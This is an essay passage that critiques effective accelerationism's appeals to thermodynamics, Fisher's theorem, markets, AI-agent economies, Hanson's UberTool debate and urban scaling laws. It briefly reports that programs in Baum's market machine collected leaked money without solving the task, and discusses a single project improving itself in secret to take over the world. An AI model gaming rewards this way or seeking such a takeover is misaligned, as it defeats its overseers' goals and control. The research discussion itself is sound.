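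*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is the most detailed reply to e/acc's use of England's work. It accepts his mathematics and examines what the theory predicts about real things. A tree turns sunlight into heat, but so does the bare soil that would be there without it. Mercury receives roughly as much sunlight in total as the Earth does, but has no life. The universe as a whole doesn't meet the theory's conditions, since as far as anyone knows, nothing outside it supplies energy.

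On the largest scale, most of the entropy that matter produces comes from black holes, so if the universe favored entropy, it would favor black holes. The essayist imagines a civilization that uses all the energy in its galaxy and then stops two black holes from merging near an inhabited system. Stopping the merger would prevent more entropy than the civilization produces in billions of years.

A reader replied that the theory only needs life to be favored in some systems, and that there are a great many systems. This seems right, but it is a much weaker claim than the one in the notes. It implies only that life is possible in places with the right chemistry, which was already known.

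### Waste and foresight

There is a better route from thermodynamics to intelligence, though it does not run through producing more entropy. *The thermodynamics of prediction* (2012) considers any system that responds to changing surroundings and so carries some memory of them. Part of that memory helps to predict what comes next, and the rest is useless. The useless part sets a minimum on the energy the system wastes:

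wasted energy ≥ kT × (information stored − information that predicts)

Here T is the temperature. If a system stores 5 bits about its surroundings and only 3 of them help predict the future, it wastes at least 1.4 kT of energy on the other 2, or about 0.69 kT per bit. A system that wastes very little must therefore be good at prediction. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) calls this a powerful argument for the emergence of predictive agents, provided that complex enough systems exist and something pushes them to be efficient.

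Supporters of e/acc can reasonably say that efficiency and energy use go together in the long run. An animal that wastes less food leaves more offspring, and the whole population may then eat more. Human beings fit this pattern well. But this version of the argument relies on natural selection, which, like capital in Land's account, favors intelligence only where it gives an advantage. Plants have no brains, yet they make up most of the living matter on Earth and capture most of the sunlight that life uses.

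### Fisher's theorem and the case for variance

E/acc also bases its argument for free markets on selection. Verdon and Bayeslord cite the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In their version, the average fitness of any population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. They conclude that a society adapts best when it lets people try many different things, and that heavy regulation slows progress by making everyone more alike.

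The actual theorem is narrower. The part of the change in average fitness due to natural selection equals the *additive genetic* variance in fitness, which is the part of the variance that can be explained by giving each gene a fixed average effect and adding the effects up.

Suppose half a population has a gene that gives it a fitness of 1.1, meaning 1.1 surviving offspring each, while the other half has a fitness of 0.9. The average is 1.0 and the variance is 0.01. In the next generation, 55 percent carry the better gene, and the average rises by exactly the variance, to 1.01. If a cold winter also lowers everyone's fitness by 0.03, the average falls to 0.98, but the theorem still holds because it covers only the part of the change due to selection.

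Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, splits the total change like this:

change in average fitness = (old effects of genes × change in their frequencies) + (new frequencies × change in their effects)

Fisher's theorem is about the first term, and the second can be large and negative. A gene for growing tall helps a tree reach the light while its neighbors are short, but helps much less once every tree has it. *Maternal-Offspring Interactions* notes that the popular version of the theorem, which equates the whole rise in average fitness with genetic variance, holds exactly only under restricted conditions. The simplest is a constant environment, but other companies, which also change, are a large part of any company's environment.

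Fisher knew all this. Frank reports that in 1941 he denied ever having written about how average fitness evolves. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher’s fundamental theorem of natural selection*, recalls that Fisher had given a fuller equation ten pages after the theorem itself:

dM/dt = W − D − M/C

M is average fitness, W is the additive genetic variance, D is the rate at which the environment gets worse, and M/C represents crowding, where C is a constant. Average fitness falls whenever D plus M/C exceeds W.

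The theorem does have a consequence that e/acc can use. A variance is never negative, so, as *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* points out, selection by itself can only improve fitness. But adding variety can lower average fitness. If a population in which everyone has a fitness of 1.0 is replaced with one in which half have 1.1 and half have 0.7, the variance rises from 0 to 0.04, but the average drops to 0.9 and is still only about 0.94 a generation later. If conditions stay the same, the fitter half will eventually take over and raise the average above 1.0, provided that nothing ruinous happens first.

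In Grafen's own model, mutation helps a population keep up with a changing environment but also scatters individuals away from whatever suits them best. His equations imply that the mutation rate that supports the largest population depends on how fast the environment is changing, and that any mutation is harmful in an unchanging environment. This supports experimentation in a fast-moving industry, but not the idea that more variance is always better.

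Selection also reduces variance, because the losers disappear. Very little variance remains in a market where one company has beaten all the others, so someone who takes Fisher's theorem as a guide to policy might well favor breaking up monopolies.

Fitness is also different from welfare. In biology it means births minus deaths, so bacteria in a hospital become fitter when they evolve resistance to antibiotics, even though this harms patients. The nearest equivalent for a company is survival and growth, which it can achieve by making better medicines or more addictive cigarettes.

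In *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a 2026 Manifold interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Verdon argued for variance without relying on Fisher. He compared a free market to many walkers spread out over a landscape, who discover more of it than one walker could. This is a better argument because it concerns discovery, and anyone can test it by comparing how often different economies invent things. It still leaves open what people in the market are trying to discover.

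### From "favored" to "good"

Even if physics did favor growing intelligence, it would not follow that anyone ought to help it grow. In the eighteenth century David Hume observed that writers on morals tend to move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step. Facts imply a duty only when combined with a premise about what is worth having.

A reader of the notes made the point with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that it is the "will of the universe" for the nutrients in her body to return to the ecosystem. Even if the doctor is right about the nitrogen cycle, that doesn't justify withholding treatment.

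It is also strange to campaign for something that a law of nature makes inevitable. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* observes that a person thrown out of an airplane cannot choose whether to obey gravity. If people can choose whether intelligence keeps growing, physics can't favor that growth very strongly. Verdon told Hsu on Manifold that progress is inevitable because it follows from the second law of thermodynamics, and that nobody can stop it. In the same conversation, he said he campaigns against AI pessimists because their policies could lead to very bad outcomes. He reconciles the two claims by saying that people can still avoid unnecessary suffering along the way. But then the important decisions are about suffering, and thermodynamics offers no guidance on those.

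By then Verdon was talking less about entropy and more about persistence. He said every system tries to last as long as possible, and must get smarter to predict an increasingly complex environment. He credited this idea to the neuroscientist Karl Friston and said he was preparing papers with people from Friston's school. He measures civilization's progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much energy they control.

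Verdon's argument involves two different quantities called free energy. Friston's is a statistical measure of how badly an organism's expectations fit what it senses, and organisms keep it low. Verdon wants civilization to capture ever more of the other kind, thermodynamic free energy. He says the two are correlated, which may be true of some organisms, but bacterial spores survive for a very long time using almost no energy.

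When people ask Verdon why he wants to maximize suffering, he replies that suffering is not an objective quantity in physics. He considers pleasure and pain a "biased and noisy estimator" of how likely a creature is to persist, and he thinks pursuing pleasure for its own sake leads to slot machines and drugs. He would rather maximize persistence directly. He compares critics who want a more human-centered morality to the people who scolded Galileo.

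Many philosophers share his distaste for a life of pure pleasure without relying on thermodynamics. His explanation of where pain came from does not show that persistence is what matters. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but couples who use contraception are not making a mistake about what they want. Being measurable does not make a quantity valuable either. Physicists can measure mass very precisely, but having more mass would not make a civilization better.

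Another possible defense is that cultures which value growth will outlast the others, so people's idea of what is good will eventually match what physics makes likely. This is a forecast about which values will be popular, and Negarestani's objection to Land, that winning does not make something right, also applies to it. Slavery, for example, lasted for thousands of years in many of the most successful societies.

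## Whether markets and firms are already superhuman intelligences

Land and Verdon say that capitalism is already a form of intelligence. The best support for this comes from ordinary economics. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) asked how a society can make good use of knowledge that no single person has. A shipper may know that a steamer is about to sail half-empty, and a foreman may know that one of his machines is idle. Facts like these soon go out of date, and statistics rarely include them because statisticians have to group together things that differ in quality or location. A central planner can't collect them in time, however clever the planner is.

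Hayek thought prices solve this problem. Suppose a tin mine closes. The price of tin rises, and manufacturers who have never heard of the mine start using less tin. Some switch to other materials, whose prices rise in turn, and other tin mines produce more. Tens of thousands of people save tin, though perhaps only a handful know why. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications network. He wrote that the price system reaches a solution a single mind could have found only with all the information scattered among the people involved.

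The well-known essay "I, Pencil" points out that nobody on Earth knows how to make a pencil from scratch, although shops sell them for pennies. Markets are therefore superhuman in at least one respect. A LessWrong post that cites the essay, *price recursion is the rational theory of reward*, goes further and describes economies as intelligent agents made of parts much less capable than the whole.

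But a superintelligence has to beat the best humans at almost every kind of thinking, and matching supply to demand is only one kind. Hayek conceded that a group of well-chosen experts may do best with scientific knowledge. His argument was about knowledge of particular times and places. A rise in the price of tin gives a manufacturer a reason to look for a substitute, but if there isn't one yet, somebody still has to invent it.

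### The Hayek machine

If a market can make intelligence out of parts that have very little, it should be possible to build a small one and observe this. The computer scientist Eric Baum tried to do so with a program he named Hayek. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) described the first version and showed that prices inside the program came to predict future rewards. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) described a much stronger version.

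Their machine is a population of small computer programs, each with its own money. At every step the programs look at the problem and bid for the right to act. The highest bidder pays its bid to the program that acted before it, acts, and then collects the bid of the program that acts next. Money comes in from outside only when the problem is solved. A program therefore profits by leaving the problem in a state that other programs will pay to take over. Rich programs create mutated copies of themselves, give them starting capital and usually take a tenth of their profits. The machine deletes any program whose wealth falls below its starting capital.

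Baum and Durdanovic tested the machine on a puzzle in which the player copies a stack of colored blocks by moving one block at a time between three other stacks. The player earns nothing until the copy is complete. Starting from random code, the economy learned to solve almost all such puzzles with stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods could handle at most eight blocks. It also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube.

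These results depended on strict rules. Everything in the machine's world had an owner, all trades were voluntary, and whatever one program paid, another received. When Baum and Durdanovic let money leak in, the programs found ways to collect it without solving anything. In another test, the two researchers chose each auction's winner by a lottery weighted by the bids instead of selling to the highest bidder, and the machine never got past six blocks.

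This is a problem for the view that the existing economy is a mind, because real economies constantly break these rules. For example, nobody owns the atmosphere, so a factory can profit while polluting its neighbors' air. Baum and Durdanovic's work is better evidence that people could use a carefully designed market to build an intelligence than that the existing economy already is one.

### Economy of Minds

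Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, revived Baum's idea with language models in place of random code. All the agents in an economy use the same model and differ only in their written instructions, which cover when to wake up and what to do. Each agent also has a fixed bid and a bank balance. As in Baum's machine, the highest bidder among the agents that wake up acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The first agent in the chain pays the house.

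Suppose a planner, an executor and a verifier work on a math problem in that order. They bid 2, 5 and 8, and a correct answer earns 10.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit if the answer is right | Profit if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 to the house | 5 from the executor | +3 | +3 |
| Executor | 5 to the planner | 8 from the verifier | +3 | +3 |
| Verifier | 8 to the executor | 10 or nothing | +2 | −8 |

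When the answer is wrong, the verifier bears the whole loss, even if the planner made the mistake. But a verifier that keeps losing 8 soon goes bankrupt. The executor then has nobody to sell to and loses the 5 it paid. Once the executor also goes bankrupt, the planner starts losing 2 each time. Over many problems, the losses move back along the chain without anyone having to find out who was at fault.

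Every agent periodically pays rent, and the system removes agents that run out of money. Some of the replacements are mutated copies of the richest agent. Others are failed agents whose instructions the language model has rewritten based on what went wrong. The system gives each new agent a fixed bid slightly above its rivals' bids, so that the agent gets at least one chance to act.

These fixed bids are surprising in a system inspired by Hayek, whose tin users respond to news by changing what they will pay. Qi and colleagues also tried adjustable bids, but fixed ones worked best. They note that adjustable bids had produced speculative bubbles in Baum's work. Prices still adapt across generations, since agents that bid too much go broke and agents that bid too little lose out to newcomers. Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid ends up within a small margin of the best possible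 agent's value, but the proof assumes that a nearly ideal agent will eventually appear. A market can select the best available agent, but something else has to produce that agent, which in this system was the language model.

The best-known result comes from MATH, a collection of competition problems. An economy of agents using Llama 3.1 8B, a small and rather weak model, solved 15.9 percent of the test problems at first. After 100 practice problems, its best run solved 57.0 percent. A single unrestricted agent with the same model scores 51.9 percent. This is impressive, because agents in the economy could write only a few sentences at a time. But the mean score was 43.9 percent, so anyone who set up such an economy once should expect it to do worse than the single agent. (The 51.9 percent is a published figure for the model, so the test conditions may have differed a little.)

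Qi and colleagues also report means and best results for three of their other four tasks:

| Task | Economy, mean | Economy, best | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems solved | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9%, single agent |
| Financial questions answered | 52.5% | 65.0% | 45.0%, single agent |
| Scientific questions answered | 8.5% | 20.0% | 1.8% mean and 5.0% best, self-improving agents |
| Cost of moving data between clouds (lower is better) | 673 | 657 | 930, program that evolves code |

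The economy won the last three comparisons even on average, but the financial and scientific tests had only 20 questions each, so each question counted for five percentage points. In the remaining task, designing how a chip carries out its calculations, the economy scored 39.3 on a measure of energy and delay where lower is better. An older specialist method scored 80.2, but a single agent with the same language model scored 43.1, so most of the improvement over the older method came from using a language model at all.

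Qi and colleagues then removed parts of the economy to see which ones mattered. On the financial questions, removing the auction lowered the score by 4.5 points on average, less than the value of one question, while removing the rewritten versions of failed agents lowered it by 26.5 points. Most of the benefit seems to have come from trial, error and revision, and only a little from the prices.

People also chose the starting roles, the reward and the order of the practice problems. When they put the hard problems first, the final math score was about 47 percent instead of 57. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John 2026), an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, reports that the economies had only 10 to 17 agents. The researchers still plan to test whether an economy beats a single model with the same amount of computing power.

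The language model learned nothing during these experiments because only its instructions changed. Qi and colleagues call this a key limitation. It matters even more for the accelerationist argument, in which profits pay for better machines. In Economy of Minds, a rich agent can produce offspring but can't buy a better language model. The experiments show that market rules can sometimes get more out of an existing intelligence.

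### Markets full of AI traders

AI agents may not trade well in ordinary markets, even if market rules can organize them. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. Smith gave each buyer a secret maximum price and each seller a secret minimum, then let them call out offers. Within a few rounds they traded close to the price that economic theory predicts, although none of them knew that price.

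In the new version, 11 buyers and 11 sellers had secret price limits between $0.75 and $3.25. Ideally, the traders make six trades per round at about $2.00 and gain $7.50 between them. In Smith's experiment, prices typically differed from the predicted price by 11.8 percent in the first round and 3.5 percent in the fifth. When all the traders were GPT-5.4 mini, the difference fell from 27.6 percent to 11.7 percent. Two larger models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed no steady improvement.

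In its worst round, GPT-5.4 averaged only 2.2 trades and captured 36 percent of the possible gains, or $2.70 out of $7.50. Its traders kept improving their offers by a single cent, waiting for someone else to concede, until the round ended. A longer round might have produced more trades, and newer models may behave differently.

The smallest model did best, though Struski and colleagues caution that they did not design the experiment to test the effect of size. Older evidence also suggests that such a market does not depend on clever traders. In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder filled a similar market with programs that made random offers, limited only by a ban on trading at a loss. The programs captured nearly all the possible gains from trade. If random traders can do that, much of the market's apparent intelligence must come from its rules, which people designed.

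Financial markets are harder, because the price of a share depends on what people expect other people to pay. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, gave 15 language models the job of forecasting the price of an imaginary asset. Six agents took part in each market, and the price was

price now = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5 percent. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is exactly 60, which is what the dividends are worth. But if everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so a forecast far above what the dividends are worth is still nearly correct.

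With some models, prices settled near 60. Others produced bubbles like those human players produce, with prices above 300 for several periods in a row. When a market mixed different models, the same setup could stay calm in one run and have repeated bubbles in the next. The most advanced models often detected that others were following the trend and joined in, which could raise their own profits but also make prices less stable, so more capable traders sometimes made the market's collective judgment worse.

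### Knowledge that does not pay by itself

Markets can give more weight to those who know more, which is one property an intelligence needs. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested this with a betting pool of Claude Opus 4.8 agents. Three agents bet on a hidden number after receiving the same clue. One always received the clue correctly, another received it wrong 10 percent of the time, and the third received it wrong 25 percent of the time.

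In theory, the gap between two agents' wealth grows at a rate equal to the gap in their information:

growth rate of A − growth rate of B = information of A − information of B

The gap between the best-informed agent and the runner-up is 0.325 per round in natural-log units. After 40 rounds, the best-informed agent should have about e^13, or 440,000, times as much money as the runner-up. It did end up with practically all the money in at least four of the five runs. Verdon could fairly cite this to support his claim that resources flow to the more intelligent. But once one agent has all the money, the odds reflect only what that agent knows, so the market is only as well informed as its best member.

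Qian also tried splitting the useful knowledge between two agents. One saw the result of a coin toss, and the other saw only whether the hidden answer matched the coin. Neither fact alone gave an agent anything to bet on, but an agent could work out the answer when Qian showed it both. Scientific discoveries often depend on combining two halves of an idea that different people hold. A market does not reward either half until somebody puts them together. This is one reason to have firms, where people can share what they know without selling it piece by piece.

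### Are companies superintelligent?

A company looks more like a mind than a market does. It has goals, records and someone in charge, and it can carry out a plan. Some people who are not worried about an intelligence explosion therefore argue that superhuman intelligences have long existed. Companies, armies and governments do things that no individual could, and they try to make themselves smarter by hiring analysts, buying computers and paying for AI research. On this view, if superhuman ability and a desire for more were enough to set off an explosion, one would have happened by now. People who hold this view may still fear the organizations that already exist.

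Luke Muehlhauser, who led the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organization, denied in 2012 that organizations are superintelligent. He pointed out that no organization is better than the best human, or even the median human, at everything humans do, including composing music and proving theorems. Organizations are also made of human brains, which must fit inside skulls, while an AI could fill a warehouse. He wanted to reserve "intelligence" for *efficient cross-domain* optimization, the ability to achieve goals in many fields without using enormous resources.

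The skeptics replied that an oil company does not need to write good music. It can hire a composer if it wants some, and it can buy a warehouse full of computers if it needs one.

A company can hire a composer, but its music will then be only as good as the composer's. An organization can far exceed its best member when the work can be divided into parts. No single person could design an airliner, for instance. When the work can't be divided, adding people helps much less. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won an internet game against more than 50,000 people, who discussed and voted on each move.

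Companies are therefore not superintelligent in the full sense. But Muehlhauser's definition does not address the skeptics' second argument. Companies are superhuman at some valuable tasks, including parts of engineering and research, and have had strong incentives to use those abilities to improve themselves. They have improved, but none has done so too fast for the rest of the world to keep up.

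### Why companies stall

Part of the explanation is coordination. Ten people can form 45 pairs, and 100 people can form 4,950, so a company that grows tenfold has about 110 times as many possible relationships to manage. Managers and departments reduce the number of necessary conversations, but they cost money, and information gets lost as it passes through them. The physicists Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West examined data on more than 23,000 public companies and found that profit per employee shrinks as the number of employees grows. Big companies can still make huge total profits, but the finding suggests that adding people is a poor way to start an intelligence explosion.

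Companies also depend on staff who think at human speed. A company can buy faster computers every year, but its managers still take just as long to read a report. It can't copy its best engineer, and when she retires, the company loses much of what she knows. Employees have their own aims, so companies spend heavily on supervision.

Rivals limit the advantage a firm gets from whatever improvements remain by hiring away its staff, taking its products apart and reading the same journals. A firm that keeps its methods completely secret avoids some of this, but loses what it would have learned from customers and suppliers.

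Robin Hanson turned this history into an argument against an explosion in a single AI project. His essay "Fund UberTool?", which opens his collected debate with Yudkowsky, starts from the observation that tools help to improve other tools. Tool A may help people make a better B, which leads to a better C, which leads to a better A. Such a circle occasionally produces a burst of rapid improvement, but it usually runs out quickly.

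Hanson then imagines a venture capitalist considering a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that improve one another, and it plans to keep improving them in private until it is so far ahead that it can take over the world. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that this could work. The plan is absurd as a business proposal, and he thought people who expected one AI project to overtake everyone else believed in something very similar.

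Hanson thought that Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, came closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that a team build computer tools, use them to think better, and then build better tools. He foresaw a great deal about modern computing, but his team did not take over the world. In *Friendly Teams*, Hanson explained that good tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that even a demonstration of modern tools would have helped Engelbart much.

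A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson* argued more simply that UberTool would fail because it is too small. If it takes $1 million to find a trick that cuts a company's costs by 1 percent, a company that spends $200 million a year recovers the money in six months, while one that spends $10 million needs ten years. Small companies therefore do better to grow before seeking such savings, but UberTool seeks them first. The commenter added that an AI might do both at once.

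Today's AI companies already sell their models to millions of customers while using the same models in their own research, and they are among the best-funded companies in the world. In a passage from *The Age of Em* quoted by Muehlhauser (2016) in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Hanson describes a small team with tiny resources that makes one big discovery about AI design. His criticism of that scenario is strong, but it applies less to a large company that improves its AI through thousands of small discoveries.

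In his other famous argument, a parody, Hanson imagined someone who discovers a general theory of "betterness" and uses it to improve at everything, including the theory itself, until he rules the world. This sounds silly because no such theory exists. A better cup of tea and a better army have almost nothing in common. Hanson suspected that "intelligence" is likewise a label for many separate skills that people have to improve one at a time.

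One reader replied that a general method for intelligence could exist even though a general method for betterness does not. Results from language models have since given this objection a good deal of support. In Economy of Minds, the planner, the executor and the verifier were the same model with different instructions, and the same approach worked on math problems, company accounts and chip design. These skills evidently have something in common that engineers can improve. But generality had limits even in that system. When Qi and colleagues gave the financial economy a generalist with access to every tool, it multiplied briefly and then shrank back to a single agent, while specialists with one tool each kept spreading.

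### When the staff can be copied

A company staffed by AIs would escape several of these limits. It could make as many copies of its best engineer as it could afford to run, and the copies would need no training. They could work all night, and faster chips would speed up the managers as well as the calculations. The company would lose no knowledge to retirement. These differences are the main reason to doubt that the history of companies is a good guide to their future.

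Copies of an agent can do more thinking, but they have no more information than the original. In Qian's betting experiments, a second agent with the same clue as the first added nothing to what the group could know. A thousand copies of a chemist could check a thousand possible reactions on paper, but they would all have to wait for tests in the same laboratory to learn which one works. If a tenth of a project consists of steps that must happen one after another, a thousand workers finish it only 9.9 times as fast as one worker, and even a million can't do better than ten times. Faster chips shorten the thinking steps but do little to shorten the time it takes to build a factory or test a drug on patients.

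Copies of a model might get along better than human colleagues because they start with the same aims. Qian put 20 copies in a game where one position gave a reward, a distant one gave a bonus, and staying close to neighbors added a little extra. The copies bunched together in all 72 runs. A company would save a lot of money if its staff agreed this easily. But when the reward and the bonus were about equally attractive, the whole group settled on one of them by chance. Identical copies may also all miss the same thing, whereas human colleagues make different mistakes and so may catch one another's.

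It is also unclear how well AI agents would coordinate when their interests differ. The traders in Struski and colleagues' experiment missed out on gains by holding out for one more cent, and those in Saxena and colleagues' markets profited from one another's errors. A company could avoid some of this by rewarding its agents for the success of the whole, as human companies try to with bonuses and shares, but someone would still have to define and measure success. Chloe Huangyuan Su, one of the creators of Economy of Minds, wants agents to propose changes to the rules of their own economy, but so far people write those rules.

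Copying by rivals would probably get worse. A human expert who changes jobs takes only what she can remember, but a thief who obtains an AI model's file gets all of its expertise and can run as many copies as the original owner. Even without theft, any company can rent a similar model from whoever sells one. To get far ahead, a company would need a model clearly better than any on the market, and it would have to keep that model to itself and give up the income from selling it.

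## Whether a city or technology hub could take off by itself

Companies tend to earn less per employee as they grow, but people in big cities earn more and file more patents, on average, than people in small ones. If larger cities invent more per person, and their inventions draw in more people, one city's growth might keep accelerating until it was far ahead of the rest of the world. Nick Land had something like this in mind when he pointed to the density of Shanghai and Hong Kong.

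The mathematics for this idea comes from urban science. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, collected data on hundreds of cities, mostly in the United States, Europe and China. They treated everyone who commutes into the same labor market as part of one city, and found that many quantities roughly follow one formula:

Y = Y₀ · N^b

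N is the city's population, and Y is a total for the whole city, such as a year's wages. Y₀ is a constant that sets the general level of Y, and b is the scaling exponent. A city with twice as many people has twice the Y if b is 1, more than twice if b is above 1, and less than twice if b is below 1.

| Quantity | Exponent b | Change per head when population doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Private research jobs (US) | 1.34 | +27% |
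| New patents (US) | 1.27 | +21% |
| Serious crimes (US) | 1.16 | +12% |
| Total wages (US) | 1.12 | +9% |
| Housing (US) | 1.00 | none |
| Road surface (Germany) | 0.83 | −11% |
| Gasoline stations (US) | 0.77 | −15% |

The last column follows from the formula, because the amount per head changes by a factor of 2^(b−1) when the population doubles. *Universities Scale Like Cities* makes a common mistake in taking an exponent of about 1.15 to mean a gain of about 15 percent with every doubling. The gain per head is about 11 percent, since 2^0.15 is about 1.11. A city of one million that produces $50,000 per head would produce about $55,500 per head at two million.

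### The growth equation

Bettencourt and colleagues then asked how a city like this would grow. They assumed that it spends everything it produces on keeping its present inhabitants and adding new ones:

Y = R·N + E·(dN/dt)

R is what it takes to keep one person for a year, E is what it takes to add one more person, and dN/dt is the number of people added per year. Substituting the formula for Y and rearranging gives

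dN/dt = (Y₀/E)·N^b − (R/E)·N

The first term is the growth the city would have if upkeep required no resources, and the second is the growth it loses to upkeep.

If b is below 1, upkeep eventually catches up with output and growth stops, as it does in animals. If b is exactly 1, the city grows by the same percentage every year. If b is above 1 and the city starts with more than (R/Y₀)^(1/(b−1)) people, output keeps pulling further ahead of upkeep. For example, if b is 1.15 and one person alone could produce only a quarter of what they need to live, the threshold is about 10,000 people, and any smaller town shrinks.

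Above the threshold, growth speeds up. Ignoring upkeep, a city that first doubles in 30 years would then produce 11 percent more per head, so its second doubling would take 27 years and its third about 24. Each doubling takes about a tenth less time than the one before, so infinitely many fit into about 304 years, at which point the equation gives an infinite population. This is a finite-time singularity. Land's list of historical thresholds has the same structure. Ordinary exponential growth has no such date, because every doubling takes 30 years.

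Bettencourt and colleagues wrote that a city would run out of resources before its population became infinite, and would then stagnate and collapse unless a major innovation changed the conditions and started a new cycle. But each new cycle starts with a larger population and so approaches its own singularity sooner. They roughly estimated that a city of one million would reach that point in about 50 years. At b = 1.15, a city ten times as large would have 29 percent less time under otherwise identical conditions. To keep growing, a city must therefore produce major innovations at shorter and shorter intervals.

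They found some support in the history of New York, whose population went through successively shorter bursts of accelerating growth. But anyone who may start a new cycle whenever growth slows down can fit the equation to a great many histories. The equation also contains nothing that produces the innovations. It gives the date by which the city needs one, but the city could simply fail to find it. (The idea has traveled a long way all the same. *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, a paper on why nobody has found alien civilizations, builds on the unbounded growth of cities.)

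### What the equation leaves out

R and E are constants in the equation, but living in a big city costs more. Bettencourt and colleagues themselves reported that housing costs rise with city size roughly as wealth does. Suppose that the cost of keeping a person and the cost of adding one both rise as fast as output per head. The advantage of size then cancels out:

dN/dt = constant × N

This is ordinary exponential growth, with no singularity. So even if big cities are more productive, their growth will run away only if their costs rise more slowly than their output.

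The equation also describes a city with no neighbors. Real cities grow largely because people move to them from elsewhere. *The growth equation of cities* (2020) concludes that large swings in migration between cities govern how their populations change. A city can grow very quickly this way for a while, but not forever, because the rest of the country runs out of people willing to move.

If the equation were right, large cities would generally grow faster than small ones. *Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize* (Musso, Rybski and colleagues, 2025) tested this with satellite data on 99 countries from 1975 to 2025 and American census records going back to 1850. In the less urbanized countries, cities of more than a million people outgrew the national average by about 7 percent. In the more urbanized ones, they grew at the average rate. South Korea and the United States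 each moved from the first pattern to the second as they urbanized. Dirk Helbing worked on both this study and the 2007 paper.

Musso and colleagues measured population, but a city's population could stop growing while the city still became richer or more inventive. That kind of take-off is closer to what accelerationists have in mind, and it depends on whether a city's size makes its people more productive.

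### Does size make people productive?

The answer depends partly on how a city's boundaries are drawn. *Urban Scaling*, Goff's review of the evidence, describes a study that drew the boundaries of French cities in about 5,000 different ways. The scaling exponent for a city's total area ranged from 0.33 to 1.29. Another group drew boundaries in England and Wales by density and found that most measures of income per head had no relationship with city size.

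Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn (2013) answer some of this well in *The hypothesis of urban scaling*. They show that cutting a real city into pieces, or lumping separate cities together, usually pulls the exponent toward 1, so a weak result may reflect badly drawn boundaries. But in France, the exponent for road area rose from below 1 to above it as the definition of a city became broader, which a pull toward 1 can't explain.

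*Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (Shalizi, 2011) raised a more basic problem, which is that larger cities have larger economies simply because they have more people. Population accounts for 96 percent of the variation in total output across 366 American metropolitan areas, but Shalizi calculated that it would account for 94 percent even if output per head were unrelated to population. Population accounted for only 24 percent of the variation in output per head.

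Shalizi also tried other curves. In one, output per head rises with the logarithm of population, so each doubling adds the same number of dollars instead of the same percentage. In another, it levels off. The typical errors in predicting a city's output per head were 26.3 percent for the logarithmic curve and 25.7 percent for the one that levels off, against 26.1 percent for the power law. These errors are too similar to clearly favor one curve, but the growth equation behaves very differently with each. With the logarithmic curve, growth is still faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. With the curve that levels off, growth eventually becomes exponential at most. Shalizi called the singularity "speculative at best".

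In their 2013 paper, Bettencourt and colleagues rejected the logarithmic curve because it implies that income falls to zero in towns below a certain size. The criticism is fair in general, but their own fit for American personal income puts that size at about one person. A singularity also depends on what happens in enormous cities, for which no one has data.

Shalizi's other finding matters more for technology hubs. In the 133 areas with complete figures, population no longer predicted output per head once he accounted for how much of each economy came from information technology, finance, professional services and company management. The two most productive metropolitan areas in 2006 were Bridgeport–Stamford in Connecticut, a center for hedge funds, and Silicon Valley, and neither was among the country's largest. A defender of scaling could reply that big cities are productive because they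 attract these industries, but Shalizi thought it implausible that adding people to a city would automatically change its industries.

Big cities also attract people who would earn more anywhere. According to Goff, a French team first found that doubling density was associated with wages about 3.5 percent higher. That estimate fell to about 1.4 percent after the team accounted for differences between workers, the tendency of productive places to attract people, and spillovers from neighboring areas. This is still a real benefit of density, but it is unlikely to make any single city take off by itself.

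### One city over time

Whether a city could take off depends on how it changes over time, but most of the evidence compares different cities on one date. Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, show that the two approaches can give completely different results. In one example, the area of each of 19 cities grew roughly in proportion to its population, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1. Comparing the same cities with one another on a single date gives an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7, which would suggest that they became denser as they grew. The results differ because the cities had different densities to begin with.

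Across 363 American metropolitan areas in 2006, total wages scaled with population with an exponent of 1.13. When Marquis and Barthelemy followed each city separately from 1969 to 2015, the average exponent was between 4 and 5. This higher figure mostly comes from wages rising everywhere, so it gives accelerationists little support. If a city's population grows by 1 percent a year while pay in every city rises by 3 percent, its total wages grow by about 4 percent. That gives an exponent of about 4 even though size had no effect.

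Kirkley (2026), in *Detectability limits of scaling laws*, removed nationwide trends of this kind from data on income in 381 metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2019. Comparing cities with one another gives an exponent of 1.071. Following each city over time gives 1.013, with a margin of error of 0.04, so income may be proportional to population. The difference between the two exponents is about what one would expect if productive people move to big cities. With an exponent of 1.013, the imaginary city that reached infinity in 304 years would take about 3,300 years.

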